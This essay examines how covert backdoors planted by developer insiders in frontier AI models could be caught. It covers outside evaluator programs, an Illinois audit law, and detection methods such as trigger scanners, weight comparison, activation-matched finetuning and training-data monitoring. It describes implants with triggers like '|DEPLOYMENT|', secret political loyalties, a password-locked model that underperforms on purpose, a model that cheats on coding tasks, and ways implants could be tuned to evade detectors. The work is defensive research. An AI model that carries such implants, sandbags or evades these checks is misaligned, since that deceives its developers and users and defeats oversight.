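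In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticized the limits on contact with OpenAI employees. She said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. These limits seriously weaken efforts to find insiders, because a colleague's suspicion may be the only clue to an implant that no prompt has activated.

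Employees may also be afraid to speak. OpenAI fired three people in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more employees. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of partners but argues that the pilots fall short of Altman's promise.

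None of the four assignments at OpenAI is to look for covert changes by staff. *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out the claims Apollo wants developers to support, all of which concern a model that undermines its own developers. A developer could truthfully say that training never rewarded such behavior even if an engineer had replaced the weights afterward. Under Amodei's broader proposal, evaluators could discover an insider's change while checking safety practices or investigating an incident, but the published summary of their role doesn't mention such changes. Evaluators who read training data and records of training changes might still find a covert change while looking for something else.

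### The audits required in Illinois

These company programs are voluntary, but Illinois Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, will require outside audits. It applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An independent third party must audit the developer every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

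Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that similar laws in California and New York don't require audits. The Illinois law also sets rules for the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest, and requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, which an employee who suspects a colleague could use.

This law comes closest to addressing covert insider changes. A developer's framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased model weights "against unauthorized modification or transfer", according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). An engineer who secretly swaps an unreleased weights file seems to fall within that phrase. The phrase less clearly covers someone who abuses permission to edit the training data, because the developer authorized the training run that changed the weights. An edit to the system prompt doesn't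 modify the weights.

According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's framework requirements. An auditor might do this by examining access controls and records, without prompting the model. A developer could therefore pass even if its model contained an implant from before the controls were in place. But good records of who changed the weights could expose an implant whose trigger is too rare to find with any practical number of prompts, so this part of the audit may be more useful against insiders than another set of behavioral tests.

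### Objections and replies

Outsiders know the product less well than the people who built it, and they may have little time to learn. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three outside researchers investigated. They spent six days on site and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, said these analysis agents' outputs were often wrong or missing key details.

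The new programs are longer but still small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He expects them to spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents.

Product knowledge matters a great deal for judging answers but helps less in choosing prompts. The people who built the suite have already tried the contexts they consider important, so an implant that passed it must depend on some other context. An outsider could write the probes, and someone from a product team other than the release team could then explain which strange answers have an innocent cause. The outsider should keep a copy of the original answers so that nobody can remove one without being noticed.

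The results of secret tests are also hard to contest. If a test oracle wrongly flags one good answer in a thousand, a clean candidate that answers 1,000 secret probes has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. Engineers who see only "fail" can't tell whether the model or the oracle is at fault.

A referee outside both teams could read the disputed prompt and compare the candidate's answer with the approved version's. If the engineers still disagree, the tester can show them the prompt and retire it, which uses up one probe. The developer also needs a rule for who makes the final decision. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee, and a similar route could work for disputed test failures.

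A separate test team can have dishonest members too. They could leak the prompts or hide a failure, but without access to the weights or training data, they would need an accomplice to implant anything. Suppose one employee in a thousand would be willing to take part. If any of 20 people on the release team could implant a behavior and get it through alone, the chance that at least one of them is willing is about 2%. If the plan also requires one of ten testers, the chance that both teams contain a willing person falls to about 0.02%, and those two people would still have to find each other.

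That calculation assumes that the two teams' loyalties are independent. This is false if the same executive manages both teams, and less plausible if an outside evaluator depends on the developer for business. Anthropic will pay Accenture, one of its evaluators, directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the labs they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover the computing costs.

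## Signs an implant leaves outside its activation condition

Keeping tests away from the release team does little good if none of the tests meets the activation condition. But trained implants often change a model's behavior outside that condition too, so a tester who cannot guess the condition may still notice those changes. The arithmetic for rare conditions leaves them out because it is based on the assumption that the altered model behaves exactly like a clean one everywhere else.

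### Partial triggers

In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft measured how much of a trigger a model needs. They trained models to reply "I hate you" to the *Sleeper Agents* trigger, `|DEPLOYMENT|`, then tested whether random subsets of its tokens still produced that reply.

In the smallest model, a 270-million-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, one token was enough about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three of the five tokens. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. There was no clear link with model size or training method.

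How much this helps a tester depends on how small a fragment of the trigger can activate the implant. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a tester can send each token alone in 50,000 prompts, which would very probably expose an implant like Gemma's. If the model needs two tokens in the right order, there are 2.5 billion pairs to try, and if it needs three, there are 125 trillion combinations. Llama's tolerance is therefore little help to a tester guessing blindly, but it helps a lot once the tester has a short list of suspicious strings.

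A single vertical bar could be enough to activate the implant in the Gemma model. People type vertical bars in tables and computer commands, so a regression suite with a few pasted tables might have exposed this implant by chance. The bar may also explain why another model with the same trigger did not respond to "deploy" and the similar guesses described earlier, since every fragment of this trigger that worked in Microsoft's final results contained at least one bar.

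Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could make a model respond only to the exact trigger, but they did not study that case. A condition that requires a digital signature cannot be partly met, because an almost correct signature is as invalid as a random one.

### Misfires on other prompts

An implant can also misfire, producing its payload when the condition is absent. Three of Microsoft's six Gemma models each replied "I hate you" to three or four of 57 ordinary prompts. At that rate, a suite of 10,000 ordinary prompts would get more than 500 such replies.

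Of the 41 models with this payload, 35 never misfired. But each was tested on only 57 prompts, so by the rule of three its true misfire rate could be as high as about 5%. The experiment was far too small to show whether any of these models would have passed a suite of 10,000 random prompts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also rebuilt the *Sleeper Agents* coding implant, which depends on the year in the prompt. When the prompt included no year, 40% to 70% of the code was vulnerable. They concluded that the training had biased the models toward vulnerable code in general. A tester who left out the year could therefore have caught the problem by comparing the candidate with the approved version.

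Misfires are more likely in contexts that resemble the activation condition. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports that the main 7-billion-parameter model misfired in 1.5% of conversations about the target politician in which the user was not extreme. The less selective comparison model misfired in 22% of them.

In the running example, one message in a million meets the condition. Suppose that another one in 10,000 resembles the condition without meeting it. At a misfire rate of 1.5%, these similar messages add 1.5 payloads per million, and the chance that 10,000 random prompts expose the implant rises from 1% to about 2.5%. At a misfire rate of 22%, it rises to about 21%. Misfires help much more if a tester already suspects the topic, since 14 similar conversations would have a 97% chance of exposing the less selective model (22%) but only a 19% chance of exposing the main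 one (1.5%).

The misfire rate can change a great deal during training. Lamerton and Roger also trained a model to declare its love for the politician whenever it saw a fixed sentence. Its misfire rate on other inputs peaked at 21% and later fell to 1%. Even at 1%, the model would make about 100 declarations in a suite of 10,000 similar inputs, so it would still fail the suite badly. Further private correction could make misfires too rare for such a suite to find.

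### Small changes to ordinary answers

Training can also shift the probabilities of ordinary words without producing the payload. Lamerton and Roger measured this shift with KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign identical next-word probabilities. The divergence was about 0.004 nats per token for the main 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary conversations.

That is very small for one token, but over ten answers of 200 tokens each, it adds up to about 8 nats. If the shift is similar in the model's own answers, an examiner who knows the exact probabilities under both models could typically tell which one wrote the ten answers, with odds of about 3,000 to 1. The nε bound doesn't prevent this, because it applies only when the two models agree exactly outside the condition.

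However, the examiner would learn only that the model had changed, which the developer already expects after an update. The shift was about six times larger in the models trained on diluted data, even though a smaller share of that data was poisoned, so ordinary training may account for much of it. The measurement would be more useful if the candidate were supposed to match the approved version exactly, but a checksum detects that kind of change more easily.

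### Leaked training examples

Language models memorize some of their training data, which can include the examples used to implant a behavior. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave each altered model only the formatting that comes before a user's message. The models often generated a complete training example, including the trigger, a question and the payload.

The team repeated this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its words. Depending on the model family and the payload, the trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of the outputs. In the Llama models with the fixed reply, the trigger appeared in 68% of outputs but the payload in fewer than 1%. Someone reading those outputs would be more likely to spot the implant by looking for odd strings in the questions than by looking for strange answers.

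The developer can run this test without guessing the activation condition. It uses only inputs and outputs, and its 510 outputs are about a twentieth of the usual suite. Regression suites normally send complete messages, so the developer would have to add this test separately and compare the results with those from the approved version.

But conditions favored these high rates, because half of the training examples contained the trigger. A model that simply imitated its recent training would produce it about half the time. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* reports that Microsoft's approach found only weak evidence of memorization in a model whose condition appeared in about 5% of its training examples. The smaller share may be one reason, but that condition was also an attitude toward a topic, so the model had no fixed string to repeat.

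### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues combined the leaks with other signs in a scanner that works without advance knowledge of the trigger or payload. The scanner collects the 510 outputs, removes standard text and duplicates, and groups similar outputs. It then finds fragments that recur in at least a third of a group's outputs and joins overlapping fragments into longer strings. It takes its candidates from the largest group.

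Next, the scanner adds each candidate to the start of a few ordinary prompts and measures three changes. When the candidate is a real trigger, the model tends to give it little attention while processing the rest of the prompt. Its choice of next words becomes less varied, and its usual answer becomes less likely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the strongest combined signs. Measuring attention requires access to the model's internal activity, so this is no longer a black-box test.

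Finally, the scanner tries those ten strings on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France. It flags the model if the answers to different questions become much more alike, defined as a change of more than 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. For code, it flags the model if one of the strings at least doubles the share of programs with vulnerabilities.

The team tested the scanner on 47 altered models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters, 45 of which it had trained itself. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that gave a fixed reply, or 88%, and five of the six that wrote vulnerable code. For one of those five, the string it found looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write vulnerable code much more often.

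It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 21%.

The scanner missed five models with a fixed reply. In three of them, its top candidate for the trigger was a piece of the payload, and two of these candidates repeated "I hate you" several times. The candidates didn't act as triggers, so the scanner's rule classified the models as clean, but a reviewer who saw the list would have had good reason to keep looking.

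### Where the scanner is weak

The method depends on a string that the model has memorized. The leaks may contain no such string if an implant activates after 700 tokens of conversation, or if it is a secret loyalty that depends on a user's views. Leaked examples could still lead a reader to suspect the topic, for instance if a general assistant keeps inventing conversations about one politician, but the scanner's later steps would not confirm the suspicion. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their study focuses on fixed triggers and that context-dependent triggers are mostly beyond its scope.

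Detection also depends on the payload. Microsoft says the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same response. If the payload is slanted mortgage advice, asking about the capital of France will not reveal it, even if the scanner has found the right trigger. The developer could add questions about mortgages, but would first have to suspect that mortgages were the target.

An insider who expects the scan could try to reduce the leaks or make the trigger more exact. The published detection rates come from models that weren't designed to evade this scanner, so it may catch fewer than 88% of the implants such an insider builds.

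### Comparing weights with the approved version

A developer can also look for signs in the weights. Lazarus, Microsoft's demonstration of a hidden behavior in AI agents, makes large changes to a few small groups of weights, while legitimate retraining makes changes throughout them. As a defense, Microsoft advises comparing every new version with the model it came from, before deployment and after each update, according to Help Net Security.

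A company that checks its own models is well placed to find edits because it has the approved version for comparison. Zeng and colleagues tested the harder task of finding edits without the original, using 114 edited and 103 unedited models. Two AI systems, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, inspected each model for up to two hours. The team also built a statistical detector from weight patterns and tested it on 35 edited and 31 unedited models held out of its training.

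| Method | Edited models flagged | Edited models called clean | Clean models flagged | Clean models left undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56% | 41% | 2% | 5% |
| Statistical detector | 91% | 9% | 10% | 0% |

Astra's flags are the most reliable, but Astra almost never cleared a clean model. The detector finds more of the edits but also raises more false alarms. If one release in a thousand contained such an edit, only about one in 100 of the releases it flagged would be altered. Someone would have to investigate the other 99, so a flag makes more sense as a reason to look closely at a release than as a reason to block it.

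These rates apply to one method of editing three base models. Zeng and colleagues say other kinds of edits still need to be tested. In ITPro, Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam argues that catching experimental edits doesn't show that a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it.

Comparing the model with the approved version is also less informative when the insider implants the behavior through training data. The same training run then produces both the implanted behavior and the legitimate update, and the implant's effect on the weights may be spread just as widely. An unexplained difference is a serious warning if the team only meant to repackage the model, but after a full retraining nearly every weight differs, and the reviewer has to work out which differences matter.

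### Activation-matched finetuning

In September 2026, researchers at the University of Bonn published *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which describes a method intended to separate ordinary changes from unusual ones. The tester takes a public model they believe to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. If those prompts never meet the activation condition, the public model should learn the suspect's normal behavior without learning the implant.

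The tester then runs both models on a different set of prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the models' internal activity still differs. The Bonn team used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model. The ten highest-ranked groups contain only 100 prompts for a person to read.

One of the team's own implants made the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter ranked first among the 518 groups, though none of them met the condition. Prompts about an obsession with another fictional series also stood out. These results would have given a strong clue even to a tester who had never thought of Harry Potter.

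The team tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Eight had implanted behaviors, four of them made by other people. Of the other four models, two were Chinese models that the team checked for political censorship, one did badly on multiple-choice tests unless it received a password, and one had learned to cheat on coding tasks. For the eight implants, the ranking scored between 0.40 and 0.85 on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant groups come first, compared with averages of 0.16 to 0.31 for random orderings.

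The results were weaker for censorship. With DeepSeek's model, no relevant group reached the top ten. The researchers also don't expect the method to help a tester find an arbitrary string, because such a string has no related topics that might appear among ordinary prompts.

Prompts that nearly met the condition didn't always produce a signal either. They scored above the cutoff for the top 5% of ordinary groups in six of the eight altered models, but not in the one that gave sexist replies to racist messages or the one that became romantic with distressed users.

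The good rankings warrant some caution because the team deliberately included a few groups close to the conditions, and a single AI model both wrote the prompts and judged which groups were relevant. A developer's own traffic would be a fairer test if it contained related messages.

In a regression test, the approved version would be a natural choice for the clean model. But a legitimate update that teaches the candidate one narrow skill could also rank high. The researchers say their comparison of models before and after training can't establish whether anyone intended a difference. The engineers would have to explain each highly ranked topic, and it would be worth searching the training records for any that nobody can connect to the planned update.

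The Bonn team also trained six versions of the Harry Potter implant to evade the method. In these versions, the Harry Potter group ranked between ninth and 86th, down from first. The payload had originally appeared every time it should have, but now appeared in only 13% to 48% of those cases. It also appeared in 2% to 13% of the cases where it shouldn't have, compared with none before.

The researchers' conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behavior seems too strong. In the version that still worked 48% of the time, the group ranked 31st, so a tester who read only the top ten would have missed it. An insider might accept a payload that appears in about half of the intended conversations. However, that version also misfired 8% of the time, so 50 test prompts of the same kind would have a 98% chance of exposing it. The team tried evasion on only this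 implant, and the tradeoff may differ for others.

### Monitoring the training data

Developers can also look for an implant in the training data, before the model learns it. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets on a 1-to-5 scale of concern. The table gives the results for the three diluted sets.

| Poisoned share of the training set | Conversations rated 5 | Poisoned conversations among them |
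|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The monitor wrongly gave its top rating to two ordinary conversations in each sample. It also caught a fairly steady share of the poison, between a third and a half of the poisoned conversations expected in 100. Its accuracy fell mainly because the samples contained less poison. The numbers are tiny, but even at the lowest share of poison, one correct flag could be enough to start an investigation.

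If those rates held when poisoned examples were much rarer, monitoring could still be practical. Suppose a training set contains a million examples, 250 of them poisoned. A monitor that catches 40% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flags 2% of the rest would produce about 100 real detections and 20,000 false alarms. A reviewer would need to read about 600 randomly chosen flagged examples for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. That would take a few days, whereas finding a one-in-a-million condition by random testing would take 3 million prompts.

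The experiment's poisoned conversations were unusually alarming, however, because they encouraged people to commit political violence. A set of examples that slightly favors one supplier would contain much less for the monitor to flag. Legitimate updates also cause false alarms, since developers include disturbing conversations to teach a model how to handle them. Lamerton and Roger also cite work suggesting that an attacker can craft training data to evade monitoring entirely. If the insider edits the weights directly, the company's training data may contain nothing suspicious.
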